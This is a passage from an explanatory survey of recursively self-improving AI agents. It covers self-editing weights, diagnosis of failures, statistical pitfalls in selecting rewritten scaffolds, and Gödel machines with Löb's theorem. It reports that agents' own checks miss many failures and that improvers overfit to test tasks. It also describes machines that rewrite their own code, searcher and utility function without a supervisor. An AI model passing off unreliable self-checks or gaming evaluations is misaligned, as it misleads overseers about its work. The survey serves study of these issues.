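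The 7-billion-parameter base model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly without any update. Training on the raw passage raised this only to 33.5 per cent. Training on both the passage and the model's own notes raised it to 39.7 per cent, or 47.0 per cent after the model had two rounds of practice at writing notes. Using notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a slightly lower score of 46.3 per cent.

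In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles, and its success rate rose from 20 to 72.5 per cent. But the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because the model could solve them with the right settings. With settings chosen by people, the model solved all eight.

SEAL's main weakness is forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues updated the model on a series of passages, one at a time, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined. The same weights store old and new knowledge, so an update for one passage can disturb what the model learned from another. A scaffold is easier to repair, because its owner can delete one bad tool and keep the rest. Zweiger and colleagues had added no protection against forgetting, but they suggest several methods that might reduce it. SEAL is also slow, taking 30 to 45 seconds to test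 each set of notes, and it requires questions with known answers.

In SEAL, the training program still calculates the change to the weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter open model that instead writes code to alter its weights directly, then compares the altered and original models on the same problems. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a similar process in which the edited model writes the next edit if it solves more held-out problems. SEAL, by contrast, discards the adapted weights after each episode.

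### How good the diagnosis is

A change can raise an agent's score even if the diagnosis behind it was wrong. Researchers can test diagnosis directly by giving a model the transcript of a failed task and asking which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this, using transcripts from teams of agents. None of its three main prompting methods found the right step in more than about 26 per cent of the short transcripts or 9 per cent of the long ones.

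Newer models do better, but they are still unreliable. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested five recent commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). The models found the right step in 43 to 52 per cent of the short transcripts and 25 to 39 per cent of the long ones, which average only 29 steps.

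A model's written explanation may also leave out relevant information that the model has. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to find the failing step from the internal activity of small open models. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right on 48 per cent of the short transcripts, while the model itself was right on only 14 per cent with the best prompt. Some of the difference may come from the classifier's training on labelled examples. It is unclear whether the larger commercial models have the same gap.

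*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a way to test an improver's diagnoses. For every edit, the improver must record the evidence, the suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. The next evaluation determines whether the edit is kept or reversed. This is stricter than checking whether the total score rose, because an edit that fixes tasks other than the predicted ones counts against the diagnosis.

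A prediction can be correct for the wrong reason, because many edits simply make the agent do more work on each task. To estimate the real improvement better, *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) gives the original scaffold as much computation as the new one and removes tricks that fit only the search tasks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run, and their best SWE-bench agent makes several attempts per task, so extra computation may explain part of its gain. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports that improvers made well-reasoned edits but gained little over simpler ways of using extra attempts. Most edits stored fixes for particular failures, and a competent agent could often work out those fixes again during the task.

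ELITE's results also raise doubts about how much the logs contribute. It read only source code, yet came within three points of two systems that had each made about 800 task attempts. Logs may matter more once an agent has no obvious faults left in its code.

Logs also help little if nothing marks a task as a failure. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents add features to a project in stages, and hidden tests check each stage. After a failed stage, the agents missed the earlier errors 94.9 per cent of the time. When the agents' own tests passed at the end of a stage, the hidden tests passed only 52.7 per cent of the time.

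In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) examine separately whether agents notice failures and whether they can repair them. They had agents write programs for games, server management and office tasks, along with checks to raise an alarm if something went wrong. They then changed the environment so that many of the programs failed. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the checks missed 52 per cent of the failures in the arcade game Seaquest, 64 per cent in server management and 89 per cent in AppWorld, a set of simulated office applications. But when the researchers called Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired at least nine-tenths of the failures its checks had missed.

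The improvement loop helps explain this gap. It kept a new version of a program only if it did its task better, so nothing rewarded reliable checks. When Cao and colleagues told Codex that only a broken check would call it back, its miss rate on new programs fell from 69 to 6 per cent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 per cent in AppWorld. Three open models still had miss rates of 84 to 100 per cent.

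## How new versions are tested and selected

After an agent rewrites its code, a benchmark score usually determines whether the new version is kept and whether later versions are built from it. These scores are noisy. The base model's output varies from run to run, so an agent may fix a bug on one attempt and fail to fix it on the next. A benchmark of 50 tasks is also only a small sample of the work the agent will have to do.

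### Why the top score is too high

Suppose a system produces 20 versions of an agent. Every version truly passes 50 per cent of tasks, and each attempts 50 tasks. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.071$$

or about 7 points. The system then picks the highest score. The largest of 20 random draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the middle, so the winner will appear to pass about 50 + 1.87 × 7.1 ≈ 63 per cent. It looks 13 points better than it is.

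Adding tasks reduces the error, but slowly. With 500 tasks instead of 50, the winner would score about 54 per cent. The error grows with the number of versions tested, and the best of 100 would score about 68 per cent on 50 tasks.

Even when versions are tested one at a time, chance can produce apparent improvements. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, consider a loop that accepts every proposal that beats the current score, although none is really better. The tenth version tested has a one-in-ten chance of scoring highest so far, the eleventh a one-in-eleven chance, and so on. With a starting agent and 19 proposals, the loop therefore accepts an average of 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 2.6 proposals, and with a thousand proposals it accepts only 6.5. A graph of the accepted scores would rise in a few early steps and then level off, as it often does when the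 progress is real.

These calculations assume that the versions' chance errors are independent. On a shared benchmark the errors are partly the same, because some tasks are easy for every version and others are too hard for any. If all 20 versions always passed the same 25 tasks and failed the rest, their scores wouldn't differ. The 13 points are a useful guide, but a real run may show less.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports a new version that beat the starting agent during the search but not on the full Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The starting agent passed 14 of the 50 tasks used in the search, and the best-scoring new version passed 19. Over three runs on all 89 tasks, the starting agent averaged 26.0 passes and the new version 25.0. The new version's main addition, a routine for checking its own work, was off by default,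 so it probably did not contribute to the score.

Running a version again on the same tasks averages out the luck of a single run, but only fresh, held-out tasks can reveal whether an edit merely happens to suit the original ones. Testing just the winner on held-out tasks corrects the reported score without improving the choice. In the example, the winner would score about 50 per cent on fresh tasks, which is accurate, but the choice among the 20 would still have been arbitrary. Retesting several leading versions before choosing helps improve the choice. If held-out scores influence that choice, however, those tasks have become part of the search, and a final test needs new ones.

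The held-out set also has to be large enough to distinguish a real gain from chance. In *HarnessBank* (2026), a rewritten scaffold gained 13.9 points on the 101 SWE-bench tasks used in the search and 5.1 points on 26 others, but 26 tasks were too few to rule out chance. The variety of tasks matters too. According to *The View from Nowhere* (2026), the 60 tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's first two stages come from two projects, 35 from Django and 25 from Sphinx. A high score on these tasks may partly reflect edits that suit Django.

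Many studies still do not report results on held-out tasks. Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60 per cent reported results on tasks that had played no part in selection. The share was 45 per cent in a random sample that a person also coded. Testing on separate tasks can change the conclusion. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the scaffold search in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* gained only 0.6 points when the search and test tasks were different.

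### Which version to build on

The highest-scoring version may be the wrong parent for new versions, even if its score is accurate. The benchmark measures how well a version repairs software, not how well its descendants will perform. A version with special handling for one kind of bug may score highly but give later versions little to build on, while a lower-scoring version may have a clearer structure that is easier to edit.

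The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents by their own scores, with some randomness. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) gives each agent's weight in this choice as $\sigma(10(s-0.5))/(1+c)$, where $s$ is the agent's score, $c$ is its number of children and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. For an agent that truly passes half of its tasks, if luck raises its score by 7 percentage points, its weight rises by a third.

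The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead judges a version by its whole lineage. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, take the idea from the biologist Julian Huxley's term "clade", an ancestor together with all its descendants. They estimate a version's value as a parent by pooling the test results of its clade:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{all tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

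CMP stands for "clade-metaproductivity". An invented example shows how it can reverse a choice:

| Version | Own tests passed | Descendants' tests passed | Whole lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 50 | 60 of 150 | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| B | 25 of 50 | 90 of 150 | 115 of 200 (57.5%) |

A's own score is 10 points higher than B's, but A's descendants have done worse than A, while B's descendants have improved on B. The system therefore extends B. The lineage figures are also more reliable, since each is based on 200 tests instead of 50.

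The system uses Thompson sampling, a standard way of choosing under uncertainty, to decide which version to extend. Always taking the highest estimate could pass over a good version that was unlucky in its first few tests. Each lineage's record is compatible with a range of true success rates, wide after five tests and narrow after 200. The system draws one rate at random from each range and extends the version with the highest draw. A version with few tests therefore sometimes gets another chance despite a low estimate, while a lineage with a long, poor record almost never does. Between A and B, B would get the higher draw about 99 times in 100. As the budget runs out, the system narrows the ranges so that it more often extends the versions with the highest estimates.

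Testing works the same way, one task at a time. The system draws from the versions' records to decide which to test next, so it can stop testing a version that keeps failing. It adds new versions only as the number of tests grows, and would have about 55 after 800 tests. At the end, it picks the version with the highest success rate on a pessimistic estimate, a sensible precaution against choosing one that got lucky on a few tasks. A version that passed 45 of 50 tasks would beat one that passed 10 of 10.

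#### How well the lineage estimate works

After each run, Wang and colleagues compared the figure each method would have used to judge a version as a parent with the best score among that version's descendants. They left the best descendant's branch out of the lineage estimate so that its results would not count on both sides of the comparison. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the lineage estimate, 0.44 for SICA's scores and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

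The size of that lead depends on the weighting, since these correlations give more weight to versions with more tests. When all versions are weighted equally, the lineage estimate reaches 0.51, compared with 0.44 for SICA and 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, it leads clearly under either weighting. The lineage estimate also benefits somewhat from hindsight, because it includes tests of descendants that didn't exist when the parent was scored.

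In a direct comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA all started from an agent that passed 40 per cent of the 60 tasks, and each had a budget of 800 task attempts. The best agent from the Huxley-Gödel Machine passed 34 tasks (56.67 per cent), compared with 32 (53.33 per cent) for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 30 (50 per cent) for SICA, which ran into repeated errors partway through. Chance could easily explain these differences. The difference in computing time is more convincing, as the Huxley-Gödel Machine needed 517 CPU-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231, or 2.38 times as many. Some of this difference comes from better scheduling, since the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs rewrites and tests side by side and leaves fewer processors idle.

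A longer run gives better evidence that the gains are real. Using 8,000 task attempts on the full SWE-bench Verified, the system raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the agent's score rose from 34.8 to 40.1 per cent, a gain about two-thirds as large.

#### What the theorem guarantees

Wang and colleagues also connect their method to the original, proof-based Gödel machine. They define a version's true lineage value as the expected score of the best agent that the search will eventually find in its lineage. Their Theorem 1 states that a system with perfect knowledge of this value could make the same choices as a Gödel machine, under these assumptions:

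- Only the final agent's score counts, and nothing that happens earlier earns any reward.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what came before.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each rewrite uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

The proof relies on the Gödel machine always having one parent and one child in this setting. It either keeps the parent or moves on to the child, and it can't go back to earlier versions. Everything it can still reach therefore lies in the lineage of the version it chooses, so that lineage's value is the expected final score of the choice. Choosing the version whose lineage has the larger value is the best possible decision, and the one the Gödel machine's proofs would support.

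The Huxley-Gödel Machine can only estimate the value that the theorem relies on, so the theorem doesn't show that the system makes optimal choices. The estimate averages past test results across a lineage, while the true value depends on the best agent the lineage has yet to produce. A lineage with one excellent branch and many broken ones would therefore get a mediocre estimate. Testing strong agents more often reduces this problem, because their results count for more in the average. The theorem also assumes that proofs use no resources, which sets aside the main practical obstacle to building a real Gödel machine.

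### Cheaper tests

Testing a new version can cost far more than writing it. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, writing a version cost about $0.12, and testing it on 50 Polyglot exercises cost about $6.

Staged testing saves money by dropping bad versions early. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, drops them after its first ten tasks. Weng and colleagues use similar stages and run only their top two versions on the full benchmark.

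A low pass mark in the first stage is enough to catch broken agents, while a high one rejects many good versions unless most agents score well above it. *The View from Nowhere* requires one solved task out of ten on SWE-bench and four out of ten on Polyglot. An agent that truly solves 40 per cent of tasks would miss the one-task mark 0.6 per cent of the time and the four-task mark 38 per cent of the time.

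Early results can also mislead for reasons other than chance. Wang and colleagues noticed that many agents passed nearly all of their first ten tasks and then did much worse on the rest. When tasks run in parallel, easy ones finish sooner, so the first results come mostly from easy tasks. Fu and colleagues avoid this by giving every version the same 50 tasks. This makes the scores comparable, but the search can overfit to those 50.

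#### Asking a model to compare two versions

SIFT, a system that Fu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, adds a much cheaper way to assess new versions. A language model judge compares the source code of two agents and predicts which will do better, without access to the benchmark tasks or any results. It compares each new version with up to ten strong existing ones, which costs about $0.44 in total and takes a few minutes of processor time instead of more than two hours.

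SIFT then turns these wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a method from the 1950s. It gives each version $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

so a version of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. The system finds the strengths that best fit all the comparisons. It chooses parents using the judge's ranking, the benchmark ranking and a penalty for versions that it has already extended many times. Work on a promising version's descendants can begin before its own benchmark run has finished.

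On Terminal-Bench, the judge's favourite passed 18 of the 50 search tasks, one fewer than the top scorer. On the full benchmark, it averaged 32.7 passes out of 89, while the top scorer averaged 25.0. The judge had noted that the top scorer's new checking routine probably did nothing on a normal run, which a benchmark score alone wouldn't reveal.

The judge's ratings matched actual Polyglot scores better when it was given the full source code (rank correlation 0.68) than when it was given only the list of changes (about 0.40). On Terminal-Bench, a weaker judge ranked the whole archive nearly as well, but only half of its comparisons among its own top five were right. With o3-mini as the coding model, SIFT reached 35.1 per cent on Polyglot with a strong judge and 29.8 per cent without a judge. Three repeats with a judge scored between 32.0 and 35.6 per cent, so the benefit is probably real.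 However, the strongest judge was a newer and more capable model than the coding model, so some of the improvement came from outside the system.

A model's judgment is a poor replacement for tests. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, three models rewrote their scaffolds for Terminal-Bench without any test results, using only their own judgment of what had gone wrong. Their average score fell from 68.2 to 67.4 per cent, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3 to 69.7 per cent.

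### Stricter rules for keeping a change

Many systems keep a change only if it improves a score on tasks that the improver hasn't seen. In *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong tested this rule in June 2026 with RSEA, a system that rewrites an agent's written instructions but not its code. RSEA learns from one set of tasks and scores each rewrite on another. It can continue from a rewrite that ties, but it replaces its best saved version only with one that scores higher. If no rewrite improves the score, it returns the original agent.

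Without the second set of tasks, RSEA scored 100 per cent on the household tasks it had learned from and 66.7 per cent on new ones. With the rule, it scored 67.3 per cent on new tasks, compared with 63.6 per cent for the original agent. The rule prevented a misleading score on the familiar tasks but barely changed the score on new ones. It was more useful in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where every rewrite lowered the score on the second set and RSEA discarded them all. Another method, which had no such rule, fell to 0.14 on WebShop, compared with 0.43 for the plain agent.

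The rule can still accept a version that is no better, because choosing repeatedly on the same tasks reintroduces selection error. In a run on customer-service tasks, RSEA's score on the second set rose from 20 to 36 per cent. On 60 new tasks, however, the resulting agent scored 40.0 per cent and the original agent 41.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule protects only the score it checks, and that this protection may not carry over to new tasks when the checking set is small.

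#### Using the same tasks safely

REUSE is designed for this problem. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways a worthless change can get through. A system may pick the luckiest of several candidates in one round. It may run so many rounds that a mistake becomes likely. Or the improver may use earlier scores to shape later proposals, so that they gradually fit the quirks of the test. Ordinary statistical corrections for multiple tests don't cover the third, because they assume that the test results didn't influence the design of the candidates.

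REUSE therefore hides the evaluation scores from the improver and reveals only which candidate, if any, was promoted. The improver can still learn freely from separate development tasks. This leaves a countable number of possible promotion histories. Each history determines which candidates are produced, regardless of the individual evaluation tasks, so the system can set its pass marks strictly enough to cover the candidates from every possible history.

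To compare a candidate with the current version, REUSE looks only at tasks where one passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better, it wins each of these with a probability of at most one half, like a coin toss. With $K$ candidates per round and $p$ promotions so far, the permitted chance of error for each comparison in round $t$ is

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

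where $\alpha$ is the permitted chance of any false promotion in the whole run. The binomial term and the powers of $K$ count the possible histories and candidates, and the other terms make the shares add up to no more than $\alpha$.

These pass marks quickly become hard to meet. With eight candidates per round, $\alpha$ at 5 per cent, and half of each share reserved for estimating the size of the gain, a candidate in the first round needs at least 11 wins and no losses. By round ten, after two promotions, it needs at least 30 wins and no losses. On a 50-task benchmark, a candidate with 12 wins and 4 losses has gained 16 percentage points and would pass an ordinary 5 per cent test, but would fail REUSE even in the first round. The method needs far larger test sets than most experiments with coding agents use.

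Sun and colleagues tried it on a smaller task, in which a language model repeatedly modified a program that predicts forest cover type. Each run lasted 200 rounds. They called a promotion false if the change brought no gain on 50,000 separate examples. The table shows some of the results with 2,000 evaluation examples.

| Rule for keeping changes | Promotions per run | False promotions in 30 runs | Real gain in points |
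|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate each round | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Search modelled on AlphaEvolve | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 |
| Error split evenly over all comparisons | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

REUSE cut the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7 per cent to zero. Splitting the error evenly also eliminated them, but it rejected most of the useful changes. With 10,000 examples, that simpler rule did nearly as well as REUSE, gaining 6.90 points compared with 7.19.

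Keeping the best candidate each round produced as large a final gain as REUSE, so false promotions did little harm in this experiment. They would matter more if each change made the agent more expensive to run or harder to understand. The guarantee also requires an evaluation set that is a random sample of the tasks of interest and has had no influence on the system. A public coding benchmark may not meet the second condition, because its tasks may be in the base model's training data.

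### Testing a change when nothing can be reset

All of these methods can restart an agent and give two versions the same task. This is impossible for an agent that manages a live server, because the server will have changed by the time a second version could try. The success-story algorithm deals with this case. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner with a single life, in which time never resets and both learning and testing use it up.

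Before each change to itself, the learner saves what it needs to undo the change. At occasional checkpoints it calculates the average reward per unit of time since each surviving change. If $R(t)$ is the total reward by time $t$ and the surviving changes began at times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_V$, it requires that

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_V)}{t-t_V}$$

For each change it keeps, the learner must have earned reward faster since that change than since the previous one it kept. It undoes its most recent changes until this is true.

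Suppose a learner made one change at time 100, when it had earned 10 points, and another at time 200, when it had earned 30. At time 300 it has 45 points. It has earned 0.15 points per step since the start, 0.175 since the first change and 0.15 since the second. The second change fails the test, so the learner undoes it. It keeps the first change, which passes, at least until the next checkpoint.

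Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the success-story algorithm credits a change with what follows it, including later changes it may have made possible. Schmidhuber and colleagues tested the algorithm on a program that searched for routes through a maze and adjusted its search after each success, with new and harder goals appearing over time. The program needed 873,000 steps in total with the algorithm and 1.82 million without it. At the end, 63 changes to the search were still in force, compared with 996 when the program kept everything. In one case, earlier changes had made the program too specialised in its solution to the fifth goal, and undoing them helped it find the sixth.

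The learner can misjudge changes because it has only one measurement for each. If the tasks become harder just after a good change, reward comes in more slowly and the learner may undo the change. A useless change made just before the tasks become easier may survive for a long time.

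## Accepting a rewrite only when it is proved better

The success-story algorithm can evaluate a change only after running with it. Six years later, one of its designers described a machine that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will bring more reward than continuing with the current code (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*). This original Gödel machine is the standard of comparison in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

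### The parts of the machine

A Gödel machine divides its time between two programs. The problem solver deals with the outside world, for example by steering a robot, and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for rewrites that provably help. It reasons from axioms, which the designers write down at the start:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory from one step to the next.
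- Software axioms give the exact starting contents of that memory, including both programs.
- Environment axioms state what the designers know about how the world responds to the machine.
- Utility axioms define what counts as reward, what computation and actions cost, and how these add up over the machine's life.

The usual rules of arithmetic, logic and probability complete the list. A standard choice of utility is the total reward that the machine can expect between the present time $t$ and the end of its life at time $T$:

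$$u = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is the probability distribution that governs the environment. The designers only need to know a set of distributions that includes $\mu$.

The searcher tries out short programs called proof techniques, which build a proof line by line. Each line must be an axiom, a valid consequence of earlier lines, or a direct reading of the machine's own memory, so a technique can't add an invalid step. Memory readings help because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to learn its output.

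Each technique also writes a candidate piece of code, the *switchprog*, which would carry out the rewrite. Once a proof ends in the required theorem, the machine checks that there is still time to act on it and transfers control to the switchprog. This code can overwrite the problem solver, the searcher and even the axioms, but not the few parts that the hardware reserves, such as the clock.

### What the proof has to show

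Schmidhuber calls the required statement the target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=1),\,Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\text{switchbit}=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $s(t_1)$ is the machine's memory at a chosen moment $t_1$, and $Env(t_1)$ is the state of the environment. The two sides of the inequality differ in one bit. If the bit is 1, the machine runs the new code at $t_1$, and if it is 0, the machine keeps the old code and goes on searching. The theorem therefore states that switching at $t_1$ brings more expected reward than continuing to search.

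A rewrite can raise the machine's score and still fail this comparison. Suppose a machine has a million steps left and earns 1 point every 100 steps, so it would earn 10,000 points if it never changed. A rewrite that doubles the rate would bring nearly 20,000. But suppose this rewrite also deletes the searcher, which would have found a way to triple the rate a moment later. Waiting would then bring nearly 30,000 points, so the target theorem is false for the doubling rewrite, and the machine can't prove it from true axioms.

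A Gödel machine can rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is better than waiting for the others its searcher might find later. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is based on this requirement. A search that accepts any improvement, by contrast, can get stuck with a mediocre one. The theorem's result is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the original searcher, because the proof compares the rewrite with continuing to run that particular searcher. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a rewrite will ever happen, and a machine that finds no proof keeps running its original program.

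Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning they don't contradict each other. This assumption seems too weak, because consistent axioms can still be false. If one wrongly states that the robot's battery never runs out, the machine could prove that a disastrous rewrite is optimal.

The searcher can replace itself under the same rule, because it is part of the code that the axioms describe. The total future reward includes gains from later rewrites, so a proof that a new searcher is worth installing must account for the rewrites that searcher will make. The machine therefore needs no separate supervisor to approve changes to the searcher. The rule also covers the utility function, which the machine can change only if the change is better according to the old one.

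### How a program can describe itself

The machine's axioms describe its code, and they are part of that code. The description would seem to need a copy of itself inside it, with another copy inside that. One line of Python shows the way out:

```python
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

This program prints its own text exactly. The part in quotation marks is a template with a gap, marked `%r`, and the final instruction fills the gap with the template itself. The program stores only the template and the instruction that completes it, not a full copy of its text.

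Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem makes the trick general. Take any computable function $f$ that turns one program into another and always gives an answer. Kleene's theorem guarantees a program $e$ such that

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where $\varphi_e$ is what program $e$ computes, and $\simeq$ means that both sides give the same output for every input. If $f$ turns a program into one that prints the first program's text, then $e$ prints its own text. If $f$ turns it into one that looks for proofs about the first program, then $e$ looks for proofs about itself.

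For the proof, let $d(u)$ be the program that runs $u$ on $u$'s own text and then runs the resulting program. Let $v$ be the program that takes $u$ and computes $f(d(u))$, and set $e = d(v)$. Running $e$ means running $v$ on its own text, which produces $f(d(v))$, and then running that program. Since $d(v)$ is $e$, running $e$ amounts to running $f(e)$.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) apply Kleene's theorem to self-improvement in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. Their $f$ simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the simulation and edits the program's text. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that does all this to itself. If the scorer accepts only valid proofs of the target theorem and the editor searches for such proofs, this program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. They also prove that a finite program that can compute any edit to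 itself, without consulting an outside copy of its code, must contain a coded description of itself and a way to decode it.

They conjecture from this that there is an "introspection threshold", below which a system can't simulate its own workings well enough and its self-improvement would stall or decay. The idea is an analogy to the mathematician John von Neumann's argument that machines below a certain complexity can only build simpler machines. They find no evidence that current language models have reached the threshold.

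The proofs give the conjecture limited support. One shows that a self-editing program of this kind can turn into any other program, but it uses a scorer that accepts every change, so it doesn't show whether the program improves. A coding agent can also read its scaffold from disk, which gives it the same information as an internal description. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang count this as outside help that makes the agent less autonomous, but there is no obvious reason it would make the agent's edits worse.

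### Why the machine may never rewrite itself

Self-reference is therefore a solved problem. The harder problem is that useful rewrites can rarely be proved better. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of these could be about good rewrites. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. No evaluator can therefore correctly judge every possible successor.

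Schmidhuber answers that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a machine with a limited life faces a limited number of events. He adds that where no proof exists, "humans cannot do much either". The first answer seems right, but the second overlooks that engineers seldom prove a change is useful before adopting it, and instead try it to see whether it helps. To prove in advance that a scrolling file viewer will help a coding agent, the machine would have to derive how a base model with billions of weights will respond to longer file extracts, on bug reports nobody has written yet.

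Small rewrites are easier to justify. One of Schmidhuber's examples is an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m. when the shops close at 8.30. It can't work out the best route in time, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying at home, and leave the route for later. The proof only has to show which option is better; it doesn't have to calculate the value of either.

Even a valid proof is only as reliable as its axioms about the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that designers must assume prior probabilities for the environment and that these are arbitrary, so a proof about the environment is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Hardware also makes errors, and Schmidhuber suggests that a realistic machine would prove only that statements are true with a certain probability. That is sensible, but it removes much of the certainty that made proof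 more attractive than testing.

Proof search can also be slow. In a language of $K$ instructions, the original searcher gives a proof technique of $n$ instructions a $K^{-n}$ share of its time. Schmidhuber proves that this is optimal up to a constant factor, but that factor is about $K^n$. With 50 instructions to choose from, the factor for a 20-instruction technique is about $10^{34}$. If that technique needed a thousand steps to write its proof, a computer running $10^{18}$ steps per second would take about 300 billion years to finish it. A Gödel machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to remove this delay, but the original searcher would first have to find a proof that the rewrite is better.

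### Löb's theorem

Better axioms and faster search would reduce all of these obstacles. In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an obstacle that these improvements would not reduce, which arises when an agent that acts only on proofs considers building a successor that works the same way. It follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

Let $S$ be a set of axioms that includes arithmetic, and write $\Box P$ for the statement "$S$ proves $P$". Löb's theorem is

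$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } S \text{ proves } P.$$

The statement $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means "if $S$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true". Anyone who trusts $S$ believes this for every $P$, but Löb showed that $S$ can prove it only for those $P$ that $S$ already proves. If $P$ is "0 = 1", for example, then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ amounts to "$S$ never proves that 0 = 1". So if $S$ could prove itself free of contradiction, it would also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

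The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as the Python program does. Let $L$ be the sentence "if $S$ proves $L$, then $P$", and assume that $S$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.

1. If $S$ proves $L$, it can also prove that it does so. Combining that with $L$ gives a proof of $P$. $S$ can follow this argument itself, so it proves "if $S$ proves $L$, then $S$ proves $P$".
2. By assumption, $S$ proves "if $S$ proves $P$, then $P$". Joining the two gives "if $S$ proves $L$, then $P$".
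3. That sentence is $L$, so $S$ has now proved $L$.
4. $S$ can verify that it has proved $L$, and by step 2 it then proves $P$.

### Why an agent cannot trust its equal

An agent that builds a more capable successor can't list in advance everything the successor will do, since an agent that could would hardly need the successor. The agent therefore needs a general proof that whatever the successor does will be safe. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, couldn't predict its moves either, but they understood how it searched and had good reason to believe that its moves were aimed at winning. The LessWrong entry *Vingean reflection* uses this example and defines the term as reasoning about a system, especially one similar to oneself, without being able to predict its exact outputs.

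Suppose that agent 1 takes an action only if $S$ proves the action safe, and that it wants to build agent 2, a faster agent with the same axioms and the same rule. It reasons as follows:

1. Agent 2 will take an action $b$ only if $S$ proves that $b$ is safe.
2. So whenever agent 2 takes an action $b$, the statement "$S$ proves that $b$ is safe" is true.
3. To conclude that $b$ is safe, agent 1 needs "if $S$ proves that $b$ is safe, then $b$ is safe".
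4. By Löb's theorem, $S$ proves this only if it already proves that $b$ is safe.

Agent 1 needs step 3 for every action that agent 2 might take, including dangerous ones. It could establish step 3 for all these actions only if $S$ proved them all safe, which would make the proofs worthless. Agent 1 therefore can't complete the proof, even though agent 2 has the same standards and agent 1 has no evidence against it.

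Adding the missing statement to $S$ as a new axiom doesn't help. The enlarged system could prove that the old $S$'s proofs are reliable, but still not that its own are. An axiom stating that the enlarged system's own proofs are reliable would, by Löb's theorem, let it prove every statement.

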